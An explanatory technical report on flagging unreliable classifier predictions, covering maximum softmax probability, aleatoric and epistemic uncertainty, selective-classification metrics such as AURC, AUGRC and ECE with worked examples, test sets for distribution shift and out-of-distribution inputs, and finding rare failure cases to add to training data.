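# Detecting unreliable machine learning predictions with data augmentation and uncertainty estimates

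## What makes a prediction unreliable, and what a flag can do

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might label an eye scan "diseased" or "healthy", or identify a handwritten figure as one of the ten digits. An ordinary classifier returns a class for every input, including those it gets wrong and those that fit no class on the list. To detect unreliable predictions, a system computes a confidence score for each answer that tends to be lower when the answer is wrong. It then flags every answer whose score falls below a threshold and hands the case to a person or a fallback rule. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, traced this idea back about sixty years, under the names "selective prediction" and "reject option".

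Data augmentation adds altered, combined or synthetic examples to the training data so that the model makes fewer errors. Uncertainty estimation produces the confidence score.

### From logits to a confidence score

Take a neural network that reads zip codes one digit at a time. For each image its last layer outputs ten numbers, one per digit, called logits. A logit can be any real number and has no natural unit. The softmax function converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into positive numbers that sum to one:

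$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest $p_k$, and that largest value is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed MSP as a simple score for finding errors, and it remains the standard baseline.

For example, with three classes, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying the logits by five raises the top probability to 0.99 without changing the order of the classes. Adding 100 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The MSP therefore measures how far the top class stands above the others. A high MSP does not establish that the image looked much like a digit, because low logits and high logits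 can produce the same value.

The formula also does not tie the MSP to the chance of being right. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, point out that training optimises for accurate outputs. They concede that the usual training loss penalises confident mistakes on the training data to some extent, but this does not make the probabilities trustworthy on new data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, show two photographs that an image classifier got wrong, one labelled "typewriter keyboard" with 83% probability and the other "stone wall" with 88%. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a digit classifier that misread only 1.69% of its test images, but its MSP on the misread images averaged 86%.

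A digit classifier's predictions are also unreliable for inputs that are not digits. Its probabilities have to sum to one over the available classes, so it cannot output "none of the above". Rudner and Toner's example is a zip-code reader given a page with a bug splattered across it. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier had an average MSP of 91% on random noise and 92% on printed letters.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the problem gets worse with distance for networks built from the common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Scaling an input up moves it outward along a straight line, which eventually enters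 a region it never leaves. From there the logits change at constant rates that differ between classes, so the gap between the top logit and the rest grows without limit and the MSP tends to 1. This holds for almost every direction, under a mild condition on the weights, and no threshold on the MSP will catch these inputs. The theorem does not apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues note, because pixel values have upper and lower limits.

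An extra class can fix part of this. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) constructs one that provably dominates the other classes far from the training data. But an insect on an envelope may not be geometrically far from that data, and a learned "none of the above" class still faces Rudner and Toner's objection that developers rarely have data representing everything it would have to cover.

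All this makes the MSP a poor probability, but it can still be a useful score, because a flag only requires that wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit experiment, a randomly chosen correctly classified image had a higher MSP than a randomly chosen misclassified one about 97% of the time. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs in a hundred classes, the figure was 87%. A real digit had a higher MSP than an image that was not a digit between 85% and 99% of the time, depending on the kind of image, even though the average MSPs for those other images were high. The ranking can also be close to useless. A grammatical tagger trained on newspaper text gave words from weblogs an average MSP of 93%, and a newspaper word had a higher MSP than a weblog word only 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

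### Four causes of error

The zip-code reader can go wrong in at least four ways, and they call for different remedies.

An ambiguous input does not contain enough information to determine the answer. For example, a hurried downstroke with a slight hook at the top may be a 1 or a 7, and people will disagree about which it is. A rare case, or edge case, has enough information, but the training data holds few or no examples like it. An example is a 7 with a bar through its stem, when the training digits come from a place where hardly anyone writes it that way.

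A shifted input belongs to one of the trained classes, but the conditions have changed. For example, the post office might buy a new scanner that makes every image paler than the training images. Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it receives in use. It can affect every input at once, whereas an edge case appears only occasionally. The boundary between them isn't sharp. If the post office starts to handle mail from a country where everyone bars their sevens, the barred seven goes from being an edge case to being part of a shift. The bug on the page is usually called an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, because it belongs to none of the trained classes and all ten possible answers are wrong.

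### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers commonly divide these causes into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty ("relating to chance") remains however much training data there is, because the input does not determine the answer. Epistemic uncertainty ("relating to knowledge") is what more data or a better model would remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin flip and a Swahili word. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give even odds on whether the coin will land heads or tails, and on whether "kichwa" means head or tail. A dictionary would remove the uncertainty about the word, which is epistemic, but not the uncertainty about the coin, which is aleatoric.

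On this scheme, the uncertainty about the hooked downstroke is aleatoric and the uncertainty about the barred seven is epistemic. In *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) also class distribution shift as epistemic, because it concerns whether the model is valid for the new inputs at all, and they add that more data from the original setting does not remove it. The bug fits somewhat awkwardly in the same category, since training on more digits would not teach the network about insects.

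Researchers dispute this split, and not only in borderline cases. One difficulty is that it depends on the model and its input. The hooked downstroke is irreducibly ambiguous to a network that receives a single digit. A network that also received the name of the town could often resolve the ambiguity, so the same uncertainty would then count as epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap when measured by one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added, although the model then needs more data to fit.

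The definitions also conflict. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, list seven schools of thought and give a simple case where they disagree. Suppose only two hypotheses about a yes-or-no question remain after training, and the answer is certainly yes under one and certainly no under the other. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to zero if it means how many remain.

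Young (2026) proves a related conflict in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. In his construction, a hidden coin flip fixes the labels in one region of the input space. All the training data comes from a second region, where the labels are random and unconnected to the coin. The standard mathematical measure counts all the uncertainty about the first region as epistemic, because knowing the result of the flip would remove it. More training data from the second region never reduces this uncertainty, but a single labelled example from the first region eliminates it. The construction is artificial, but the scanner case resembles it, since a few labelled images from the new machine may reveal much more about that machine than another million images from the old one.

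Even once the definitions are settled, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which the two estimates for the same inputs had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so both detected OOD inputs about equally well. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, think two terms are too few for all the quantities that researchers want to discuss, and would start instead from the decision at hand and the consequences of getting it wrong.

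The dispute matters less for the flag itself, which has to catch answers that are likely to be wrong, whatever the cause. The cause does affect what to do next. A 2026 tutorial on medical imaging by CREATIS-MYRIAD recommends further tests for the patient when aleatoric uncertainty is high, and new training examples or augmentations when epistemic uncertainty is high. A person can sometimes reduce even "irreducible" uncertainty by doing something the model cannot. *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Henning, 2026) describes a factory camera placed at an angle where dust and an impurity look identical. More labels will not help the model tell them apart, but a worker can pick up the part and turn it.

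### The selective classifier

A model with a flag attached is called a selective classifier. It has three components: a classifier $f$, a confidence score $s$ and a threshold $\theta$. For an input $x$ it outputs

$$\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } s(x) \ge \theta \\ \text{no answer (abstain)} & \text{if } s(x) < \theta \end{cases}$$

A selective classifier is judged by its coverage, the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk, the error rate among those answers. Raising the score threshold for answering lowers coverage. It also lowers selective risk if correct answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. A designer can cap the risk and look for the highest coverage, or fix the coverage and look for the lowest risk. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) treats these as separate problems.

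Geifman and El-Yaniv's experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, gives an idea of how many predictions a system might have to withhold to reduce its error rate. Their network classified 93.54% of the images held out of training correctly. They used the MSP as the score and aimed for an error rate of 1% among the answers the system gave. They set the threshold on half of the held-out images, about 5,000, and checked it on the other half, to guard against a threshold that happened to suit the images used to set it. Labelled examples kept out of training and used to tune scores and thresholds are called validation data. On the check images, the system answered 78.6% of the time, and 0.92% of its answers were wrong.

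If the overall error rate was the same in both halves, the network made about 320 errors on the 5,000 check images. The system withheld about 1,070 answers, of which around 290 were wrong and roughly 780 were correct. About 36 errors got through. With a perfect ranking, withholding only the 320 or so wrong answers would have brought the error rate to zero.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) separates the causes of the gap between a real system and that ideal. One cause is that the score ranks some right answers below some wrong ones. A better score would close only part of the gap, because the rest comes from noise in the data, the limits of the model, the small samples used for tuning, and other sources, including distribution shift.

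### What each tool can do

Before a model is put into use, developers can augment its training data with examples of conditions they foresee, such as paler digits, tilted digits, or sevens with a bar drawn through them. If the altered images resemble real ones and the labels are still correct, the network may learn to read such digits properly, which prevents those errors. Geifman and El-Yaniv, for example, trained their network on flipped, shifted and rotated copies of its photographs. The weakness of augmentation is that someone has to foresee each condition. Rudner and Toner describe a self-driving car that trained on the roads of San Francisco and then has to drive through a Boston winter. Engineers who know about the move can prepare for snow fairly easily, but in most cases nobody can list in advance everything that a deployed system will meet. Augmentation also can't make an ambiguous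 downstroke legible.

Uncertainty estimation deals with the errors that remain. The MSP is the score that needs the least computation. A well-known alternative is the deep ensemble, in which several networks trained separately on the same task process the same input, and the system averages and compares their predictions. The networks tend to agree on inputs that resemble the training data and may disagree on inputs that do not, so their disagreement can serve as a measure of uncertainty. The measure is imperfect because all the networks may return the same wrong answer. Haußmann and colleagues warn more generally that most such methods are calibrated only when the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training data. A shift in the inputs that makes the classifier fail can therefore make the uncertainty score fail too.

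Data augmentation and uncertainty scores cannot replace each other. Even an excellent score can at best send every barred seven to a clerk if the classifier was never trained on them, while a heavily augmented classifier with no score will still return a digit for the bug. The two also interact, because any change to the training data changes the logits and therefore the MSP. Hein and colleagues used this effect to reduce the network's confidence on noise and on unrelated photographs. They added noise images to the training set, with a target that spread the probability evenly over all classes. Other augmentations may change the scores in unintended ways.

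That interaction largely determines the order of work. The builder first decides how to measure whether the flags find the errors, then looks for rare cases and adds them to the training data. This comes before scoring because retraining changes every score computed earlier. The builder then chooses a confidence score, calibrates it so that predictions given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, and sets the threshold on validation data. Someone has to keep checking the system once it is in use, because the coverage and selective risk measured beforehand hold only as long as the inputs stay similar.

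## How to measure whether flags find the errors

Which method comes out best can depend on the test, so the choice of test comes first. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, using two measures of how well a score finds errors. On five of the six datasets, the top three scores differed between the two measures. A builder who looks at the results first can therefore pick the measure that suits a favourite method. Earlier research offers little guidance on which measure to use. *Towards Clear Expectations for Uncertainty Estimation* (Bouvier, Maggio and colleagues, 2022) reviewed eight papers and found no shared protocol. Some checked only calibration, while others tested whether the scores found errors or OOD inputs.

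### Ten predictions worked by hand

Suppose a digit classifier reads ten digits. The table lists its predictions from most to least confident. The last column gives the selective risk if the system accepts that row and every row above it.

| Rank | Confidence | Prediction | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 0 |
| 2 | 0.98 | right | 0 |
| 3 | 0.97 | right | 0 |
| 4 | 0.96 | wrong | 0.250 |
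| 5 | 0.90 | right | 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.85 | right | 0.167 |
| 7 | 0.80 | right | 0.143 |
| 8 | 0.70 | right | 0.125 |
| 9 | 0.60 | right | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.55 | wrong | 0.200 |

The mean confidence of 0.83 is close to the accuracy of 0.80, yet a strict confidence threshold makes the accepted answers worse. If the system accepts only predictions with a confidence of at least 0.96, it answers four inputs and gets one wrong, a selective risk of 25%. With no flag, the risk is 20%.

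Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under it (AURC) is the average of that column. If $e_{(i)}$ is 1 when the prediction at rank $i$ is wrong and 0 when it is right, then for $N$ predictions

$$R_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_{(i)}, \qquad \text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

A lower AURC is better, and the example's AURC is 0.1196. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as the selective risk to expect if someone picks the coverage uniformly at random. A post office wouldn't pick its coverage that way, so it helps to report the risk at a few plausible coverages too. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, uses 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%. In the example, the risks at those coverages are 20%, 14%, 12.5% and 11%.

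AURC cannot reach zero if the classifier makes any errors. With a perfect ranking, the two wrong answers would rank 9th and 10th, and AURC would be 0.0311. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) proposed subtracting this minimum from the measured AURC to get the excess AURC. Here the excess is 0.0885.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the ranking more directly. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Hendrycks and Gimpel's ranking figures for the MSP are AUROC values. The example has eight right answers and two wrong ones, which makes 16 right-wrong pairs. Three right answers score above the error at rank 4 and all eight score above the error at rank 10, so AUROC is 11/16, or 0.69.

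### What the ranking measures hide

AURC weights very confident errors heavily. An error at rank $r$ raises the selective risk from that rank on, so it adds $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=r}^{N}\frac{1}{k}$ to the AURC, a form that *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) also uses. The error at rank 4 contributes 0.110 of the 0.120, and the error at rank 10 contributes 0.010. In a test set of 10,000 predictions, an error at rank 1 adds about fourteen times as much as one at rank 5,000.

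Traub and colleagues object to this weighting. Selective risk suits someone who has just received an accepted answer and wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. They argue that it is the wrong quantity to average over thresholds, and they propose the generalized risk, which divides the accepted errors by all inputs and not just by the accepted ones. At the 0.96 threshold this is one in ten, not one in four. The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) has a simple formula in terms of accuracy:

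$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot \text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$$

In the example, this gives 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07. The first term is the amount added by poor ranking, and the second is the best value any ranking could reach with this classifier. In a test set of 10,000, an error at the top of the ranking counts only about twice as much as one halfway down.

The difference matters on real data. Traub and colleagues compared two systems on CIFAR-10. One used Deep Gamblers, which trains the network with an extra output for abstaining, and the other used Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats each prediction with random parts of the network switched off. The Deep Gamblers system was more accurate and had the higher AUROC, but its AURC was worse because of a handful of very confident errors among its 446. Most of the images behind those few errors were ambiguous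 or mislabeled, so AURC may partly measure mistakes in the test labels.

The choice between AURC and AUGRC does not always matter. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) reached the same conclusions with both. AURC's emphasis on the top ranks might even be justified for a system that will accept only the most confident 10% of its predictions, although reporting the selective risk at 10% coverage would be clearer.

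AUROC and excess AURC can improve even when a classifier makes more errors. If the ninth prediction in the table becomes wrong too, while every confidence stays the same, AUROC rises from 0.69 to 0.81 and excess AURC improves from 0.0885 to 0.0760, because the new error has a low score and is easy to catch. AURC gets worse, from 0.120 to 0.141, and so does AUGRC, from 0.070 to 0.085. A builder who compares two classifiers by AUROC alone can therefore choose the one that makes more errors.

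Excess AURC still depends on a classifier's accuracy, although researchers introduced it to compare classifiers of different accuracy. Under the 2018 paper's approximation for a large test set, a random score has an excess AURC of about 0.18 on a classifier with a 20% error rate and about 0.02 on one with a 2% error rate, even though the score is useless in both cases. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) divides the excess by the value for a random score, so that 0 means a perfect ranking and 1 means a random one. The ten predictions get 0.52. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules, uses the same correction. For any given classifier, the corrected measure is a rescaling of AURC, so it still gives heavy weight to confident errors.

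If every error counts as 1, none of these measures reflects how serious an error is. A wrong first digit in a zip code may send a letter across the country, while a wrong last digit may send it to the next town. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems with errors at the same ranks have the same AURC and excess AURC, even when one system's errors are far more serious. AURC and AUGRC can both use a graded loss instead of 0 or 1, but the builder has to supply it.

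Published AURC values may also follow different conventions, and they are comparable only if they were calculated the same way. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) integrates the curve from the first accepted prediction instead of from zero, which makes its values slightly larger. It also warns that pooling predictions from several training runs can give a very different result from averaging the AURCs of the individual runs. In the example, a plain average of the ten generalized risks gives 0.08, while the formula gives 0.07.

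### Calibration measures answer another question

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares the mean confidence in each bin with the accuracy there:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{mean confidence}_b\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. With four bins of equal width, seven of the ten predictions fall in the top bin, with a mean confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.86. The other three have a mean confidence of 0.62 and an accuracy of 0.67. ECE is then 0.06. But a single bin gives 0.03, and a hundred bins give 0.27. Larger test sets reduce this dependence on the bins without removing it, so a report of ECE should state how many bins it used.

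The Brier score needs no bins. For a confidence score, it is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The Brier score in the example is 0.155, and about 60% of that comes from the wrong answer with a confidence of 0.96. A multiclass version compares all the class probabilities with the true class, and its values are not comparable with the binary ones.

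The next table shows these measures for the same ten predictions with three different sets of confidences. The last row is artificial because constructing it requires knowing the answers.

| Confidence score | ECE (four bins) | Brier | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidences | 0.06 | 0.155 | 0.69 | 0.120 |
| 0.80 for every prediction | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 | 0.200 |
| 0.52 if right, 0.51 if wrong | 0.28 | 0.236 | 1.00 | 0.031 |

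Giving every prediction a confidence of 0.80 produces a perfect ECE but no useful flags. The scores of 0.52 and 0.51 have the worst ECE and Brier score in the table, but a threshold between them catches both errors and nothing else. ECE therefore cannot show whether flags work. The Brier score depends on both ranking and calibration, so a better value may come from either. ECE and the Brier score are worth reporting when someone will read the confidence as a probability, but most calibration methods change the ranking very little.

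AUGRC has the fewest of these problems for comparing whole systems, and it is best reported with the selective risk at the intended coverage. AUROC is still useful for comparing scores on one fixed classifier.

### The gap to perfect ranking

These measures show how large the shortfall is but not where it comes from. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, by Stephan Rabanser and Nicolas Papernot, splits it by coverage and by cause. If a classifier has accuracy $a$, a perfect ranking would give an accuracy of 1 among accepted answers up to coverage $a$, and $a/c$ at higher coverage $c$. The selective classification gap $\Delta(c)$ is this ideal accuracy minus the system's actual accuracy at coverage $c$. For the ten predictions, the gap is 0.25 at 40% coverage and zero at 90%. The average gap over all coverages is the excess AURC.

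Rabanser and Papernot bound the measured gap $\hat\Delta(c)$ by five terms:

$$\hat{\Delta}(c) \le \text{Bayes} + \text{approximation} + \text{ranking} + \text{statistical} + \text{miscellaneous}$$

The Bayes term is the average chance, over the accepted inputs, that even the best possible classifier would be wrong. One experiment designed to isolate this term added noise to an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents of points until the crescents overlapped. Another tested a CIFAR classifier on the images whose human labellers disagreed most. In both cases, more noise meant lower accuracy among accepted answers. Collecting several labels per example, or training with a loss that tolerates wrong labels, can help when the noise comes from careless labelling, but neither will resolve an input that is itself ambiguous, such as a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7.

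The approximation term measures how much less likely the model is to be right than the best possible classifier on the inputs the model accepts. The paper's formula doesn't quite match that description, because it penalises a perfect two-class classifier for correct answers in one of the classes, but the bound does hold for the quantity described. On the crescents, a small neural network left a smaller gap than logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary. On CIFAR-100 and a dataset of car models, larger networks came closer to the ideal than a simple one. Ways to reduce the gap are to use a more capable model or train the existing one to imitate a stronger one.

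The ranking term is the difference in the average chance of a right answer between the inputs an ideal ranking would accept and those the system accepts. For this term, Rabanser and Papernot tried four approaches to confidence on each of three network designs. A deep ensemble of five networks reduced the gap most. Dividing the logits by a constant improved ECE but left the gap largely unchanged. If the ranking term is the largest, the builder needs a different score.

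The statistical term comes from the limited size of the test set. Only more validation data can reduce it, and it shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. For instance, a selective risk of 1% measured on 1,000 accepted answers means about ten errors, and that count would typically vary by about three by chance.

The miscellaneous term covers training that stopped short of the best solution and, more importantly, distribution shift. Rabanser and Papernot sheared, rotated and moved the crescents, corrupted CIFAR-10 images at increasing severity, and tested a cancer detector on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data. The gap widened as the shifts grew stronger. They recommend adapting the model to the new conditions or giving more weight to training examples that resemble those conditions.

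The right-hand side is an upper limit, so its terms can add up to more than the gap, and one change can affect several of them. A larger network, for example, may also rank its answers better. A builder therefore can't use the bound to attribute, say, 40% of the gap to noise. It is more practical to copy the experiments, changing the labels, the network or the score one at a time and checking whether the gap changes.

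### Which test sets are needed

A system needs at least four kinds of test data, because a score can work well on one kind and badly on another. Ordinary data, held out from the same source as the training data, provides the baseline. Corrupted data shows how well the flags find errors as conditions worsen. ImageNet-C, for instance, applies 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into a thousand classes. Corrupted data is easy to make and the correct labels are already known, but it covers only the kinds of damage that someone thought to simulate.

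Natural shifts are more realistic but harder to collect. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) used ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers find difficult, and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of the trained classes. They held out ObjectNet, a set of photographs that other researchers had collected independently, for a further check.

Corrupted and naturally shifted images still belong to trained classes, so the classifier can get them right. A score that drops on every unfamiliar image would detect the shift well, but it would flag right answers along with wrong ones. The test on these sets should therefore be whether right answers score higher than wrong ones, as on ordinary data.

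Every accepted answer on an OOD input is an error. OOD inputs range from near to far according to how much they resemble the trained classes. For a digit classifier, a handwritten letter is near and a squashed bug is far. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested CIFAR-100 classifiers on near inputs, which were other everyday photographs, and far inputs, which included handwritten digits, house numbers and textures. They removed 2,502 overlapping images from the near sets and 1,305 from the far sets, because a test that includes such images can penalise a system for recognising a class it was trained on.

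The label "OOD" needs checking in each study. Bouvier and colleagues made their OOD data by splitting tables on one column. In an income dataset, they trained on men and treated women as OOD. But women's incomes still fall into the two trained classes, so by this report's definitions this is a distribution shift rather than OOD.

The proportion of OOD inputs also affects the result. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, the MSP had an AURC of 0.203 on the near mixture and 0.368 on the far one, although far inputs should be easier to spot. The far mixture may contain more images that the system can only get wrong, because it draws on four datasets and the near one on two. Li and colleagues suggest that existing methods target far inputs, but that should make the AURC lower on the far mixture. A builder should mix the test data in roughly the proportions expected in use, and should not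 compare near and far values directly.

### Two scores with two thresholds

One score may not suit both misread digits and inputs that aren't digits. Li and colleagues therefore give each input two scores, one for whether it belongs to the trained classes and one for whether the predicted class is right. The system accepts a prediction only if both scores clear their thresholds. They call their measures DS-F1 and DS-AURC (DS for "double scoring").

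DS-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall, the share of all in-distribution inputs that the system accepts and gets right. The reported score is the highest that any pair of thresholds achieves. DS-AURC counts each accepted OOD input as an error but measures coverage over the in-distribution inputs only. When several pairs of thresholds give the same coverage, DS-AURC uses the pair with the lowest risk. Joint measures like these let Li and colleagues compare ordinary training with CutMix, an augmentation that improved OOD detection but made the ranking of errors worse.

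The next table shows DS-AURC for three classifiers, first with the MSP alone and then with a second score added. For each classifier, the second score is the one that gave the lowest DS-AURC on far inputs.

| Classifier and trained classes | Near, MSP alone | Near, two scores | Far, MSP alone | Far, two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.202 | 0.201 | 0.368 | 0.313 |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | 0.241 | 0.226 | 0.098 | 0.077 |
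| DINOv3 ViT-L/16, ImageNet | 0.168 | 0.146 | 0.048 | 0.039 |

The second score reduced DS-AURC by 15% to 21% on far inputs. On near inputs, the reduction was under 1% for the smallest network and 6% for DeiT-B. Li and colleagues conclude that a second score adds little when the OOD inputs resemble the trained classes. However, the reduction on near inputs was 13% for DINOv3, a much larger pretrained network. The improvements look smaller in DS-F1. For ResNet-18, the best value rose from 57.0 to 59.2 out of 100 on far inputs and from 67.4 to 67.7 on near inputs.

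Two scores can never do worse than one on these measures, because the system can always set one threshold low enough to accept everything. The measures also rely on thresholds chosen using the test answers, which a deployed system doesn't have. Li and colleagues tested the effect of this by choosing thresholds on CIFAR-100 mixed with CIFAR-10, then applying them to CIFAR-100 mixed with handwritten digits. Two scores reached an F1 of 26.0, against 24.4 and 24.9 for the single scores. With the best thresholds for the second mixture, two scores would have reached 31.9. Adding a second score therefore gained 1.1 points over the better single score, while reusing thresholds from the first mixture lost 5.9.

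### How simple baselines have fared

A good result means little without a simple baseline on the same data. In 2022, Bouvier and colleagues compared several uncertainty methods with simple baselines on seven tabular datasets. For finding errors, the baseline was the highest class probability, which is the MSP for a neural network. For detecting OOD inputs, it was the average distance to the ten nearest training examples with the same label. No elaborate method clearly beat the baselines. On error detection, a deep ensemble's total uncertainty and its highest class probability both had an AUROC of 0.798. On OOD detection, the distance baseline had an AUROC of 0.639, compared with 0.579 for the best uncertainty score.

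Some of these ties were unavoidable because all seven tasks had two classes, and with two classes the usual measure of total uncertainty ranks predictions in the same order as the highest probability. The study's warning about weak comparisons in the field was fair, but it could not show that elaborate scores are useless on tasks with many classes.

Later tests on images have mostly confirmed that the MSP is hard to beat at finding errors. Shin and Kim compared it with 18 other scores on five networks, each under 77 corruptions and natural shifts. On ViT-B/16, a widely used image network, none of the 18 had a lower excess AURC than the MSP, averaged over the shifts. Many were designed to detect OOD inputs, and those that did not use the MSP often did much worse. The strongest alternative combined the MSP with a measure of how unusual the network's internal features were. It matched or beat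 the MSP in 289 of the 385 cases but did clearly worse in some of the others.

Shin and Kim's method, CANARY, also adds information from the internal features to the MSP. In their own tests, it matched or beat the MSP in 382 of 385 cases, with negligible losses in the other three. Average AUROC rose only from 0.8537 to 0.8545 on ViT-B/16, where the MSP was already good, and from 0.832 to 0.841 on EfficientNet-B4, where the MSP was weaker.

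Shin and Kim rely mainly on excess AURC, which they describe as comparable across networks of different accuracy, although there is evidence against this. They also report AUGRC and AUROC, and the choice of metric affects how large an improvement looks. On EfficientNet-B4, the strongest rival's excess AURC was 5% lower than the MSP's (0.0831 versus 0.0875), but its AUGRC was about 0.1% better and its AUROC was no better.

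## Finding rare cases and adding them to the training data

A classifier can fail badly on a rare condition while its overall accuracy hardly changes. Suppose a classifier names the nearest road user in photographs taken from a car, and 40 of its 10,000 test images show fog. It misreads 16 of those and 199 of the others, so its error rate is 40% in fog and 2% elsewhere. Fixing every fog error would raise its overall accuracy only from 97.85% to 98.01%, a difference that chance could produce between two test sets of this size.

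To find and fix such failures, the builder lists the conditions the system will meet, then searches error logs and subgroups of the test data for weak spots. For each weak spot, the builder counts the real examples and sets some aside for testing before anyone uses them to train a model or tune a simulator. The builder then chooses a way to add more examples, checks their labels, retrains the classifier and tests it on the real examples set aside.

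### Searching for weak spots

The list of conditions comes mostly from people who know the setting. A driver will think of fog and low sun, and an engineer may think of a dirty lens or a replacement camera. Error logs can add conditions that nobody listed, but they contain only the errors that someone noticed.

A program can also search labelled data for subgroups with many errors. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a subgroup $S$ whose average loss exceeds the overall average by more than a chosen margin $\epsilon$:

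$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss} \mid S] > \mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] + \epsilon$$

The search also prioritizes slices with similar members, since a person has to work out what they have in common. It needs validation data because a deep network often fits its training examples almost perfectly, leaving few errors to find in them.

Some methods group images by the network's internal features and leave a person to name each group. Others tag the images first and search combinations of tags. *HiBug2* (2025) used tags to find a weak slice of white teddy bears in a sitting pose. It then repaired the classifier with 20 more matching images from held-out data, and the classifier did much better on that slice. The paper also reports finding no standard way to evaluate such methods. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses data with known weak subgroups. It takes the ten images that a method assigns most strongly to a slice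 and counts how many belong to the true subgroup. This tests whether a person looking at the top of the list would recognise the problem.

A wide search will find some bad-looking subgroups by luck. If a classifier has the same 2.15% error rate everywhere and a program checks 1,000 subgroups of 40 images each, about ten will have an error rate of 10% or more. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), a paper on auditing language models, reports that a tool called SliceLine found a 93% error rate in a subgroup of questions about long documents, defined by a combination of three properties. The paper treats such subgroups as candidates, not confirmed findings, and warns that a long combination is not evidence that each of its properties causes errors. A builder should therefore confirm a weak spot on fresh examples. Sixteen errors in 40 foggy images is far more than luck would produce, but the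 true error rate in fog could still be anywhere from about 26% to 55%.

### Collecting real cases and giving them more weight

Real examples of a rare condition are the best data to add, if the builder can get them. Collecting them is practical when the condition is common in some other place or season, but it can also be nearly impossible. *FlyAwareV2* (2025), a dataset of drone images, contains no real footage of heavy rain or dense fog, because flying in such weather is difficult and few such images exist elsewhere. Real images can also be mislabeled. Fog that hides a pedestrian from the camera also hides the pedestrian from the person labeling the image, so it helps to label from a second sensor or a clearer frame of the same scene.

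Resampling and reweighting make more use of the examples already collected. Resampling draws the rare images more often during training, and reweighting multiplies their loss. Drawing a foggy image ten times as often has roughly the same average effect as multiplying its loss by ten. A typical weighting formula comes from Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping*, who trained networks to recognise ten genetic disorders from photographs of patients' faces:

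$$w_c = 0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{n_{\min}}{n_c}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of training images in class $c$ and $n_{\min}$ is the number in the smallest class. The rarest disorder had 41 images and a weight of 1, while the most common had 312 and a weight of 0.57. This correction is mild, because the most common disorder still carried about four times the total weight of the rarest, down from 7.6 times without weighting. The formula assigns weights by class, and fog is a condition rather than a class, so the builder would have to tag the foggy images before using the formula for them.

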